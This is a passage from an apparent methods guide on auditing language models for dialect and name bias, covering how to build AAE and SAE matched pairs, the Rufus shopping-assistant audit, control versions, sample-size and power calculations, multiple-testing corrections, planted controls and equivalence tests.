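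Language models convert text almost as cheaply as rules do, and usually more fluently. To build *EnDive* (2025), a set of tests in five dialects, researchers showed GPT-4o three example translations per dialect and had it convert the rest. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave a model 11 features of AAE grammar with examples, and left out respellings such as "dat" for "that". AAE speakers rated the realism of its sentences at 7.97 out of 10, against 7.62 for an earlier converter that also used a language model. They didn't rate any sentences written by people, so it is hard to know how good 7.97 is.

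Sandoval and colleagues did include human texts. When the models were prompted with a few real examples of AAE, Black American raters found their AAE as authentic as the human AAE and didn't consider it mocking. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, got less favourable results from prompts without examples. They asked three models to invent interviews and tweets, then counted grammatical features. Llama 3 used habitual *be* only 14% as often as people did. In the interviews, Gemma 2 used "ain't" three times as often as real speakers, while GPT-4o-mini almost never used it. The invented speakers also tended to come from poor and violent neighbourhoods.

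The examples may explain why the two studies disagree, though the studies also measured different things. In both studies, the models composed new text. A model that converts a fixed message has less room to invent a violent neighbourhood, but it can still overuse some dialect features and neglect others. Harvey and colleagues advise against using language models to convert text between dialects because earlier studies found that the models exaggerate dialects.

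Instructions can introduce errors too. Zhou and colleagues illustrate habitual *be* in their prompt by changing "he is in his house" to "he be in his house", which replaces a statement about where he is now with one about where he usually is. A model that followed this example could make the same mistake with "my sister is at work".

For letters to landlords, the best compromise is probably to have software or a model draft the AAE versions and pay AAE speakers to correct every one. Speakers should also write some letters from scratch, so that the auditor can check whether the two sets produce similar gaps between dialects.

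### An audit of Amazon's shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues propose that auditors choose a chatbot, collect realistic user requests, convert them into several dialects, and compare the quality of the answers. They prefer to get the wording from speakers of each dialect, but recommend Multi-VALUE when that costs too much. They tested the method on Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app.

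The researchers took example questions published by Amazon, kept the SAE originals, and converted them into AAE and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made four forms of each version: unaltered, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and the same with typos added. This gave 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination of dialect and form. They typed the prompts into the app by hand and recorded whether each response from Rufus expressed uncertainty, for instance by asking for clarification, and whether it was wrong.

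Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than in SAE, and was significantly more often unsure in Indian and Singaporean English. Many of the errors came from a missing "is". Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts) when a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" It answered incorrectly 69% of the time (25 of 36) when the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", usually because it searched for other jackets.

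That difference is far too large to be chance, but the 144 prompts appear to be variants of only six questions. Dropping "is" also removes the word order that marks a question, and half the forms had no question mark. "This jacket machine washable" looks like a search query. SAE speakers also drop "is" from casual questions, so Rufus might fail them in the same way. AAE speakers would still get worse service, since the omission is a regular part of their grammar.

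Harvey and colleagues also report that typos did more harm in the other dialects than in SAE. To test such an interaction, an auditor compares two gaps. If $E$ is the error rate, then

$$I = (E_{\text{AAE, typos}} - E_{\text{SAE, typos}}) - (E_{\text{AAE, clean}} - E_{\text{SAE, clean}})$$

Suppose typos raise the error rate from 10% to 15% in SAE and from 20% to 40% in AAE. The gap grows from 10 points to 25, so $I$ is 15 points. If typos raised both error rates by the same number of points, $I$ would be zero. In the Rufus audit, answers varied significantly across the combinations of dialect and form. But when both versions had typos, only Singaporean English produced significantly more incorrect answers than SAE. With 30 prompts in each group, the audit could easily have missed real differences, so the finding about typos is less certain than the one about dialect.

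The audit also exposed a weakness in Multi-VALUE. The atlas lists 76 features that occur at least rarely in Appalachian English and 32 that do in Chicano English. Many Chicano English prompts therefore came out identical to the SAE ones, while some Appalachian English prompts changed so much that the researchers discarded them and tried again. A larger gap for one dialect may partly reflect how many rules the software applied.

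### Checking the pairs

Whatever the source of the pairs, the auditor should first show them to speakers of the dialect who didn't write them. Raters should judge naturalness and sameness of meaning separately, because a fluent sentence may have the wrong meaning. Deas and colleagues also had raters judge tone. On a scale of 1 to 5, human translations into mainstream English scored 4.53 for meaning and 4.67 for tone, while GPT-4's scored 3.96 and 4.21. Including some human-written texts, as that study did, gives the scores a reference point.

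Raters need to know the situation too. An AAE speaker may find "she be at work until six" natural but never write it to a landlord. The auditor can ask raters whether someone might send this message. People who don't speak AAE can check that the street name and the hour are unchanged, but speakers should check forms such as habitual *be*.

The next step is back-translation, in which a person or model that hasn't seen the original translates the AAE version back into SAE. Differences between the original and the back-translation suggest that the meaning may have changed. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 100 exam questions, using GPT-4 Turbo to translate. Two people and GPT-4 Turbo then compared the results and, on average, found no difference in meaning in 93.7% of cases. In one of the other cases, a question about which statement "is true" used "hold weight" in the AAE version and "is significant"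 in the back-translation.

Back-translation can miss an error that the return translation reverses. If "he is in his house" becomes "he be in his house" and then returns as "he is in his house", the SAE texts match although the AAE means something else. Back-translation can also flag a correct AAE text when only the return translation is wrong. AAE speakers therefore need to check the AAE itself, and back-translation is best used to choose which pairs they should check again.

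Last, the auditor compares the two halves on features that shouldn't differ much:

- **Length.** The landlord message has 39 words in SAE and 37 in AAE, which is unavoidable because AAE can drop "is". A difference of ten words would suggest that someone had added or removed content.
- **Formality.** Counts of contractions, slang, greetings and swear words would have exposed the problem with the paired tweets.
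- **Topic.** Both halves should contain the same claims, with no new details about the writer's life.
- **Spelling.** Typos and respellings such as "movin'" should appear in both halves or neither, unless the auditor wants to test them.

The auditor should compare each pair as well as the averages, in which opposite differences cancel.

### Three control versions

Even a careful pair leaves open why a model treats the two drafts differently. It might react to AAE, or it might do the same with any text that contains apparent errors, sounds casual or uses less common wording. The auditor can test this by adding three SAE versions of the landlord message, each changed mainly where the AAE version differs from the base text:

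| Version | Changed wording | What comparing it with AAE separates from dialect |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with typos | "My sister is movign in with me and she is usualy at work until six… We don't have ayn pets." | Error |
| Informal SAE | "My sister's moving in with me and she's usually at work till six… No pets." | Informality |
| SAE paraphrase | "My sister will be moving in with me and she is at work until six most days… We have no pets." | Rewording |

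The typos should leave the facts readable, so "six" has to stay intact. The informal version should avoid forms such as "gonna" that are also common in AAE. Several paraphrases are better than one because the model may happen to handle a particular phrase well.

Suppose the average politeness of the rewrites is 6.0 for the original SAE drafts, 5.9 for the paraphrases, 5.8 for the drafts with typos, 5.4 for the informal SAE drafts and 5.0 for the AAE drafts. The gap between the original SAE drafts and the AAE drafts is 1.0 point. Rewording lowers the score by only 0.1 and typos by only 0.2, while informality lowers it by 0.6. If the AAE and informal SAE drafts are equally casual, casual wording doesn't explain the remaining 0.4 points. The auditor can't subtract all three effects from the gap, because they may overlap.

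If the AAE message scored the same as the drafts with typos, that would suggest the model treats correct AAE grammar as a mistake, because the AAE message contains no errors. In pairs like those in ReDial, the AAE text may contain real typos and extra slang, so comparing it with the drafts with typos helps to show whether a flaw in the pairs produced the gap.

Lin and colleagues ran a version of the typo control. Across the models they tested in late 2024, the average share of problems solved fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE. The AAE problems also had higher perplexity, so the researchers added typos to the SAE problems until both sets were equally hard to predict. The larger models still did worse on AAE, so unfamiliar text in general doesn't fully explain their drop.

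Lin and colleagues also used Multi-VALUE's rules to add AAE grammar to the SAE problems. In four of the five models they compared, even the strongest setting lowered performance less than the speakers' own versions did. They attribute the rest of the drop to the conversational norms of AAE, such as saying "wrap it up" where the original said "encode the answer". But "wrap it up" and "gotta", another expression that distinguished the two sets, are common in casual American English. Without an informal SAE version, the study can't show how much of the remaining drop comes from AAE and how much from a casual style.

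### Meaning that exists in only one variety

No control can separate a dialect from everything it conveys. Deas and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Jessi Grieser, which found that African American speakers may use AAE grammar to bring race into a conversation without mentioning it. An SAE translation can keep every fact and still lose that meaning, but adding an explicit mention of race would say more than the speaker did. The problem is clearer in the texts that their translators gave up on. Dropping those texts makes the remaining pairs cleaner but less typical of how people use AAE.

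In the landlord message, "usually" conveys when the sister works but not what a reader might infer about the tenant from the choice of *be*, such as warmth or a refusal to write formally to a stranger. The SAE version also has a social meaning, since it can make the writer sound educated or distant. A model that responds to these meanings is responding to the dialect, and the auditor has to decide whether the instruction justifies the response.

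Matched pairs also leave out differences in what people choose to write about, so they could miss part of the prejudice. For this reason, Hofmann and colleagues tested unmatched AAE and SAE texts as well as matched ones. An auditor could similarly ask AAE and SAE speakers to write to the landlord in their own words. The results would be closer to what real tenants receive, but if one group mentioned pets more often, the auditor could no longer tell whether the model was reacting to the dialect or to the mention of pets.

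## Running the audit and choosing its size

Once the pairs are ready, the auditor has to decide which comparison matters most and how many messages to send. An auditor can miss a real bias by sending too few messages, or find one that doesn't exist by trying many comparisons and reporting the largest gap. Most of the protection against both mistakes comes from decisions made before sending the model any messages.

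### Fixing the main comparison

The auditor first posts one main comparison, with a date, where others can check it. For the landlord messages, it could be the average politeness of rewrites signed with white names minus the average for those signed with Black names, across all base texts and wordings of the request. Without this commitment, an auditor with five scores, four wordings and three models has 60 gaps to choose from. Even if names made no difference, about three of the 60 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

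The plan should also include a rule for scoring replies that don't give a single rewrite, such as when a chatbot asks for the landlord's name or offers two versions to choose from. The auditor should report how often these replies occur under each name. If Lakisha gets them more often than Emily, leaving them out would hide a difference in service.

Analysis plans sometimes turn out to have faults. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients depended on names. They had fixed their analysis in advance, but then noticed that their planned set of tests would count some of the same data twice. They changed the set, disclosed the change and reported both results. Four comparisons were significant with the new set and six with the old one, so readers can see how much the change mattered.

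### Sending the messages

Besides starting a new conversation for each message, the auditor switches off memory and custom instructions, except where stored memory carries the cue. It also helps to send the two messages in a pair close together in time and in random order, so that a change in the service affects both names equally.

Tenants word their requests differently, so an auditor can use several, such as "Make this more professional" and "Can you polish this for my landlord?", as long as both members of a pair get the same one. A gap that appears under only one wording may be weak evidence of what most tenants receive.

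The auditor also needs to record the exact model version, the date, the settings and any standing instructions the product adds. Companies can update a model without changing the name users see. Morla and colleagues logged the version of their main model when they collected data in June 2026. The software they used in August reported only the model's tier, so they can't confirm from their records that they tested the same version both times.

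A model's temperature controls how much its answers vary. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model keeps the sister's working hours in 55% of Emily's letters and 45% of Lakisha's. If a temperature of zero made it always take the likelier option, it would keep them in all of Emily's letters and none of Lakisha's, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 100. If the shares were 95% and 85%, it would keep them in every letter, and the gap would disappear.

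A temperature of zero doesn't reliably remove the noise either. Morla and colleagues sent a model three identical requests at that setting and got two different decisions. They explain that computer chips can add up rounded numbers in a different order from one request to the next.

### Measuring the noise floor

To find the noise floor, the auditor sends some of the messages several times unchanged. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) did this by having each of six language models review ten scientific papers ten times, rating them from 1 to 10. The standard deviation of a single paper's ratings was about 0.5 points for four of the models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A one-point difference between two reviews is therefore much weaker evidence of bias if they come from Gemini than if they come from one of those four models.

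Suppose politeness scores for the landlord letters have a variance of 1, of which 0.18 is noise between repeated runs. Two rewrites of the same message under the same name would then differ by about 0.48 points on average. A bias of 0.1 points would be impossible to see in a single pair, but over 300 pairs, chance alone would typically shift the average difference by only about 0.03 points.

Some of the noise may come from the judge that scores the letters. The auditor can measure this by having the judge score the same letter several times. If the judge contributed 0.06 of the 0.18, averaging three scores per letter would cut its share to 0.02 without any more rewrites.

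### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs needed depends on $V$, the variance of the difference between the two scores in a pair. With $n$ independent pairs, the measured gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{V/n}$, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true gap. In the usual test, the measured gap counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true gap.

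An auditor also wants a good chance of finding a gap that does exist, and 80% is a common target. Measurements scatter around the true gap $\delta$, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true gap must therefore lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

If each score has a variance of 1 and the correlation between the two scores in a pair is $\rho$, then $V = 1 + 1 - 2\rho$. The two letters in a name pair come from the same message, so a high correlation of 0.8 is plausible, and $V$ is 0.4. To find a gap of 0.1 points, the auditor needs

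$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 314 \text{ pairs}$$

An auditor who sent different messages under the two names would lose the benefit of the correlation. $V$ would be 2, and the audit would need about 1,570 messages for each name, or 3,140 rewrites instead of 628.

The left-hand formula gives the detection floor when the number of pairs is already fixed. With 100 pairs, the floor is $2.8\sqrt{0.4/100} \approx 0.18$ points. An audit of that size would usually miss a true gap of 0.1, so finding no gap would be weak evidence that none exists. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs, because the gap is squared in the formula for $n$. A gap of 0.05 therefore requires 1,256 pairs.

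The dialect test may need more pairs than the signature test because its two drafts differ in more than a name, so their rewrites may be less alike. If the correlation fell to 0.5, the auditor would need 785 pairs. A pilot with a few dozen pairs gives a rough estimate of $V$, which is safer than using the figure from a different test.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Some outcomes have no scale, such as whether a rewrite keeps the sister's working hours. For these, McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the two letters differ. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only Emily's letter keeps the hours and $c$ the number in which only Lakisha's does, the test statistic is

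$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose 10% of pairs are discordant, 6.5% in Emily's favour and 3.5% in Lakisha's, a gap of 3 points. The difference within a pair can be only 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is close to the share of discordant pairs. The auditor needs about $7.85 \times 0.10 / 0.03^2 \approx 870$ pairs. In a typical audit of that size, 57 pairs would favour Emily and 30 would favour Lakisha, giving a statistic of $27^2/87 \approx 8.4$. If 20% of pairs were discordant and the gap was still 3 points, the auditor would need twice as many pairs.

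Field researchers face the same calculation. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, point out that the share of discordant pairs is hard to know before an experiment. They used data from an audit in which 300 employers each received two applications, one of them from a person with an arrest for a minor offence. In their later chapter in the handbook *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018), they report that 39 employers called back only the applicant with no record and 27 called back only the one with the arrest. The gap was 4 points, and 22% of pairs were discordant. By the formula above, 300 pairs could reliably detect only gaps of about 7.6 points or more, and detecting a 4-point gap would have taken about 1,080 pairs.

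The chapter also tests the common belief that matching always makes an experiment more efficient. The three sociologists calculated how many employers a researcher needs for a 90% chance of finding a 5-point gap. If 85% of employers treat both applicants alike, a matched design needs 603 pairs, and if 75% do, it needs 1,035. Sending each employer only one application never takes more than about 2,100 per group. Matching becomes the worse choice when employers treat the two applicants differently more than half the time, and needs 2,305 pairs at 45% agreement. (The chapter prints this last figure as 55% agreement, but its formula gives 2,305 only at 45%.)

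High agreement within pairs doesn't guarantee that matching helps, since two letters can agree just because the outcome is rare. Suppose the model drops the working hours from 3.5% of Emily's letters and 6.5% of Lakisha's, and never from both letters in a pair. Then 90% of pairs agree, but the message's content doesn't influence which letters lose the hours. An unmatched audit would need about 825 letters per name, slightly fewer than the 870 pairs in the matched audit. If the model kept the hours in about half of all letters and 90% of pairs still agreed, the unmatched audit would need about 4,360 letters per name. Pairing saves work when some messages are consistently harder for the model than others.

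### More texts or more repeats

An auditor can also gain precision by running each message several times and averaging the scores. This reduces the noise but doesn't affect real variation between messages. A name might matter more in a complaint about the heating than in a request for a viewing, and no number of repeats will change that. Miller's version of the formula separates the two:

$$V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

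Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference across messages, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the noise variances of the two rewrites, and $K$ is the number of times the auditor runs each input. In the landlord audit, $\omega^2$ is 0.04 and each rewrite has a noise variance of 0.18, so $V$ falls from the earlier figure of $0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4$ with one run per input to $0.04 + 0.36/5 = 0.112$ with five.

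| Runs of each input | Base texts needed | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | 628 |
| 2 | 173 | 692 |
| 3 | 126 | 756 |
| 5 | 88 | 880 |
| 10 | 60 | 1,200 |

Running each input once always takes the fewest calls, because a new text averages out both kinds of variation and a repeat averages out only one. But calls are often the cheapest part of an audit. Morla and colleagues put the cost of 1,080 calls to one of Anthropic's smaller models at about $2.20. If an AAE speaker charged $5 to check each pair in the dialect test, using repeated runs to cut the number of texts from 314 to 88 would save $1,130 and require 252 extra calls. However, 88 messages cover fewer of the situations that tenants write about. The benefit of adding runs fades after five or ten per input, and the auditor would still need 32 texts even with unlimited repeats.

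Repeated runs help more when noise makes up more of the variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many standard tests and found that the noise in their answers usually exceeded the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points to differ significantly. Pairing their answers by question lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. An audit compares one model with itself rather than with another model, so the variation between texts may be smaller still, at least when only the name changes.

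Estimating the noise requires at least two runs per input. Morla and colleagues compared 50 profiles run twice with 36 profiles run three times. These designs require 100 and 108 calls, respectively, for each group of names. Both had a 97% chance of finding a group effect half as large as the standard deviation of the noise. They recommend the design with three runs because the third run gives a better estimate of the noise floor.

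### Why a few names limit precision

The calculations so far treat "Emily" and "Lakisha" as if they stood for their groups perfectly. In practice, a model may respond differently to two names from the same group. Suppose these name effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and that the auditor uses five names per group, each on every message. The average effect of five names has a variance of $0.1^2/5 = 0.002$, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 0.004. Even with unlimited messages, the detection floor can't fall below

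$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1^2}{5}} \approx 0.18$$

The 314 pairs that seemed enough to find a gap of 0.1 would then have a floor of about 0.20. With only two names per group, as in Young and Matthews's test of pain assessments, the floor under the same assumption would be at least 0.28. These figures are slightly optimistic because an auditor with so few names can only roughly estimate how much names vary.

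An auditor can solve this problem by adding names, but not by adding messages. With 40 names per group, 517 messages would bring the floor back to 0.1. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions only about the ten names tested can ignore this source of error.

The same reasoning applies to the wording of the request. If the gap varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.05, an audit with four wordings can't have a floor below 0.07.

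### Messages that belong together

The formula for $n$ also assumes that the base texts are independent. Auditors often enlarge a small collection by rewording each message, but rewordings of the same message tend to show similar gaps. If an auditor turns 63 landlord messages into 315 by wording each one five ways, and all five versions of a message share the same true gap, the detection floor is about 0.12 instead of 0.10.

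The error is larger when an auditor treats repeated runs as new texts. Ten messages run 100 times each under both names give 1,000 pairs of letters. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.4/1000} = 0.02$ and the floor would be 0.06. But the audit covers only ten messages, whose true gaps differ, so the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.04 + 0.36/100)/10} \approx 0.066$ and the floor is 0.18. A test that used a standard error of 0.02 would often report a gap where none existed.

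Miller found an error of about this size in ordinary tests of Anthropic's models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Its remedy, a standard one, is to resample each question together with all its paraphrases.

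For the landlord audit, this means auditors draw 63 messages at random from the original 63, allowing the same one to come up more than once, and include every rewording and repeat of each. They calculate the gap, repeat the draw several thousand times and use the spread of the results as the standard error. Free software such as the *evalci* library (2026) can do this. It uses decades-old methods to handle paired scores, grouped texts and corrections for running many tests.

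### Testing many comparisons

The main comparison is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. Most auditors will also want to look at other scores. If names had no effect on any of five independent scores, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five scores must meet a 1% threshold. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. Finding a gap of 0.1 then takes about 470 pairs instead of 314.

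The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It aims to keep false findings to an average of 5% of everything the auditor reports as significant. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. The largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. The landlord audit might give these results:

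| Score | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Dropped claims | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Formality | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Length | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| Invented claims | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without a correction, the auditor would have reported four gaps. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would have reported only the gap in politeness. The Benjamini–Hochberg method works when the tests are independent or tend to move together, as politeness and formality probably do. A stricter variant, Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows for any relationship between the tests. When Morla and colleagues applied it to their 34 comparisons, three remained significant instead of four.

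### The largest gap among several groups

Many audits compare more than two groups and report the gap between the highest and lowest results. This gap grows with the number of groups even when the model treats them all alike, for the same reason that the tallest and shortest of six people usually differ more in height than two people picked at random.

Morla and colleagues discovered the problem in their own work. They had given models profiles under names from six groups, combining three ethnicities and two genders, and measured the spread of the six scores for each profile. An early draft compared this spread with the difference between two runs of the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias. They later proved that a ratio above 1 is what chance alone would produce. For noise that follows a bell curve, the spread of $k$ scores exceeds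 the difference between two by these factors:

| Groups | Expected ratio with no bias |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

In the landlord audit, two rewrites of the same message differ by an average of 0.48 points by chance alone. With six rewrites, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores would be $2.25 \times 0.48 \approx 1.08$ points. Averaging over many messages shrinks these gaps but doesn't eliminate them. With 314 messages, chance would separate the averages of two groups by about 0.03 points, and the highest and lowest averages of six groups by about 0.06.

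The same is true of yes-or-no outcomes. If a model drops the working hours from 10% of letters at random, there is an 18% chance that two letters will differ in whether they include the hours, and a 47% chance that a set of six will contain at least one such difference.

The remedy is to compare the spread of six scores with the spread that noise alone would produce in six scores. When Morla and colleagues did this, the number of results above the noise floor fell from 32 to 10 out of 40. They attribute those ten to a model that answered so consistently that its noise floor was close to zero, which makes any ratio to it unreliable.

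They also used a test that doesn't need a noise floor. If names make no difference, the six scores for a message are equally likely to be matched to the groups in any order. The auditor shuffles the group labels within each message, recalculates each group's average, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The p-value is the share of 10,000 shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The test has to use group averages because shuffling never changes the highest and lowest scores for a single message.

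The two methods can disagree. The shuffling test will detect a bias that always lowers the same group's score by a tiny amount, even though that bias may barely widen the spread within each message. It will not detect a wide spread in which a different group comes last each time.

### Planted controls

An audit may find nothing because the model is fair or because the audit cannot detect bias. A planted control helps to distinguish these cases. The auditor can first create a comparison with no bias by sending every message twice under the same name and labelling the resulting letters set A and set B. A sound analysis should report a significant gap in about 5 of every 100 such comparisons. The auditor then subtracts 0.1 points from every score in set B. With 314 pairs, the analysis should find this planted gap in about 80 of 100 attempts.

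The auditor has to change the letters to test the judge as well as the statistics, because changing the scores tests only the statistics. Suppose the auditor takes 870 pairs with no gap and deletes the sister's working hours from 26 of the letters in set B, which creates a gap of 3 points. If the judge detects only 80% of the deletions, the measured gap will be about 2.4 points, and real gaps of this kind are probably larger than they appear.

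Another option is to make the model itself biased. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had found little difference in how models rated papers rewritten in the style of native and non-native English speakers. This could have meant that the models were fair or that the rewrites were too alike. So they told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated the test on 126 papers. GPT-5.5 then rated the native-style version higher 6.8 times as often as it rated the non-native-style version higher, up from 1.3 times, which showed that the rewrites did contain a difference a biased model could detect.

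This control planted a strong bias of unknown size, so it doesn't show that the test would have caught a weak one. Planting gaps of several sizes is more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* and reliably recovered differences of 0.25 places in a ranking, but not differences of 0.1. A control is most useful when the planted gap is about as large as the smallest one the auditor would want to detect.

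### Showing that a gap is too small to matter

To support a finding of no meaningful difference between the two names, the auditor needs an equivalence test. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, because a small audit will often miss a real gap. The auditor chooses in advance a margin below which a gap would be too small to matter, then tests whether the true gap is within that margin in both directions. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each direction gets its own 5% test.

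With a margin of 0.1 points, the landlord audit could end in any of these ways:

| Pairs | Measured gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 314 | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.09 | No meaningful gap |
| 314 | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.11 | Undecided |
| 314 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.18 | A gap, possibly a meaningful one |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.07 | A gap, but too small to matter |

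A measured gap of 0.05 is inconclusive with 314 pairs, but with 3,000 pairs it shows both that the model treats the names differently and that the difference is below the margin.

Showing equivalence can take more pairs than detecting a gap. If the true gap is zero, an auditor needs about 343 pairs for an 80% chance of confirming that it is below 0.1. If the true gap is 0.05, the auditor needs about 990, because the true gap is closer to the 0.1 margin.

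The margin depends on a judgement about what matters to tenants, which statistics can't supply. An auditor who chose it after seeing the results could always make it wide enough to include them. The auditor can ground the choice by measuring how far the politeness score falls when someone deletes "thank you" from a letter, and setting the margin well below that. The finding covers only the average over all messages, where gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

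## Telling bias apart from other causes of a gap

A significant gap shows that something made the two sets of rewrites differ, but not that the model is biased against a group. One group's scores may vary more than the other's. The model may react to any small change in its input, or copy the style of the draft it receives. The form of the question can also create a gap or hide one.

### Equal averages and unequal spread

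The economists Heckman and Siegelman, who criticised hiring experiments with actors, raised another objection in 1993 that applies even to perfectly matched experiments. When the outcome is yes or no, two groups with the same average can get different results because one varies more.

Suppose landlords offer a viewing whenever a caller's overall impression on them passes a threshold $c$. The researcher controls the script, but not the warmth or hesitation in each caller's voice. Two groups of callers make the same impression on average, which counts as zero, and impressions in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of callers who get a viewing is

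$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With spreads of 1 and 1.5, the results are:

| Threshold | Group with spread 1 | Group with spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict landlords) | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| −1 (lenient landlords) | 84.1% | 74.8% |

Strict landlords accept only callers who make an unusually good impression, so they accept more callers from the more variable group. Lenient landlords reject only callers who make an unusually bad impression, so they reject more callers from that same group. The direction of the gap therefore depends on how strict the landlords are, even though each landlord holds both groups to the same standard.

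Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, plots this effect for the same two spreads. He concludes that audits can find discrimination when none exists and can also hide it. He used this argument to assess audits in Chicago, Washington and Denver, in which Black and white testers applied for the same jobs. He wrote that only "a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in the results.

That judgement is too sweeping for Washington. In 46 of the 241 Washington pairs, only the white tester got the job, compared with 14 in which only the Black tester did. McNemar's test gives 17.1, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. Overall, white testers got the job 36% of the time and Black testers 22%. In the model above, unequal spread could produce those rates without bias only if the white testers' impressions varied about twice as much as the Black testers' did, which is possible but not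 established by the objection.

### Neumark's correction

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) presents a way to separate bias from differences in how much each group's results vary for other reasons. The researcher sends both weaker and stronger applications from each group. A stronger application helps every group, but it helps less in a group whose results vary more for other reasons. Comparing how much application quality helps each group therefore shows how this variation differs between them.

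An auditor of rewriting could vary the number of errors in the base text. Suppose the outcome is whether a judge calls the rewritten letter ready to send. If $q$ is the quality of the draft and $\gamma$ is the bias, which is negative when AAE counts against the letter, then

$$P_{\text{SAE}} = \Phi\left(\frac{q - c}{\sigma_{\text{SAE}}}\right) \qquad P_{\text{AAE}} = \Phi\left(\frac{q + \gamma - c}{\sigma_{\text{AAE}}}\right)$$

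With drafts of only one quality, the auditor has one percentage for each dialect and can't tell $\gamma$ from a difference in spread. Two levels of quality provide enough information. Suppose clean drafts lead to letters that average one point above the threshold, and drafts full of typos to letters that average one point below it. The spread is 1 for SAE and 1.5 for AAE:

| Draft | SAE | AAE without bias | AAE with a bias of −0.5 |
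|---|---|---|---|
| Many typos | 15.9% | 25.2% | 15.9% |
| Clean | 84.1% | 74.8% | 63.1% |

An auditor who used only the drafts with typos would see a gap in favour of AAE when there was no bias, and no gap when there was bias.

To recover the bias, the auditor converts each percentage back into its position on the bell curve. In SAE, cleaning up the draft moves the result from −1 to 1, a distance of 2. In the biased AAE column, it moves from −1 to 0.33, a distance of 1.33. Dividing 2 by 1.33 gives 1.5, the ratio of the spreads. Multiplying the AAE positions by 1.5 gives −1.5 and 0.5, and the bias is the half point by which both fall below the SAE positions.

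The method assumes that a typo does equal harm in both dialects. This may be false, since a model that treats AAE grammar as a mistake might react differently to further mistakes. Neumark's test for such problems varies several features, such as typos and a missing street name. If only the spreads differ, the ratio between a feature's effects in the two dialects should be the same for every feature. The method also assumes a bell curve and a fixed threshold.

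When the task is rewriting, a good chatbot may correct every typo, so that clean and error-filled drafts produce equally good letters. The auditor would then have no effect of draft quality to compare with the gap, and would need to vary something the model can't repair, such as whether the draft says which flat the tenant wants.

When Neumark simulated experiments without discrimination, the usual analysis produced gaps of up to about ten percentage points in either direction, and the correction removed them. He then reanalysed Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, which had included weaker and stronger applications. The simple analysis estimated the penalty for a Black name at about 3 points. Separating out the effect of spread raised the estimate to between 5.4 and 8.6 points, depending on the data and controls.

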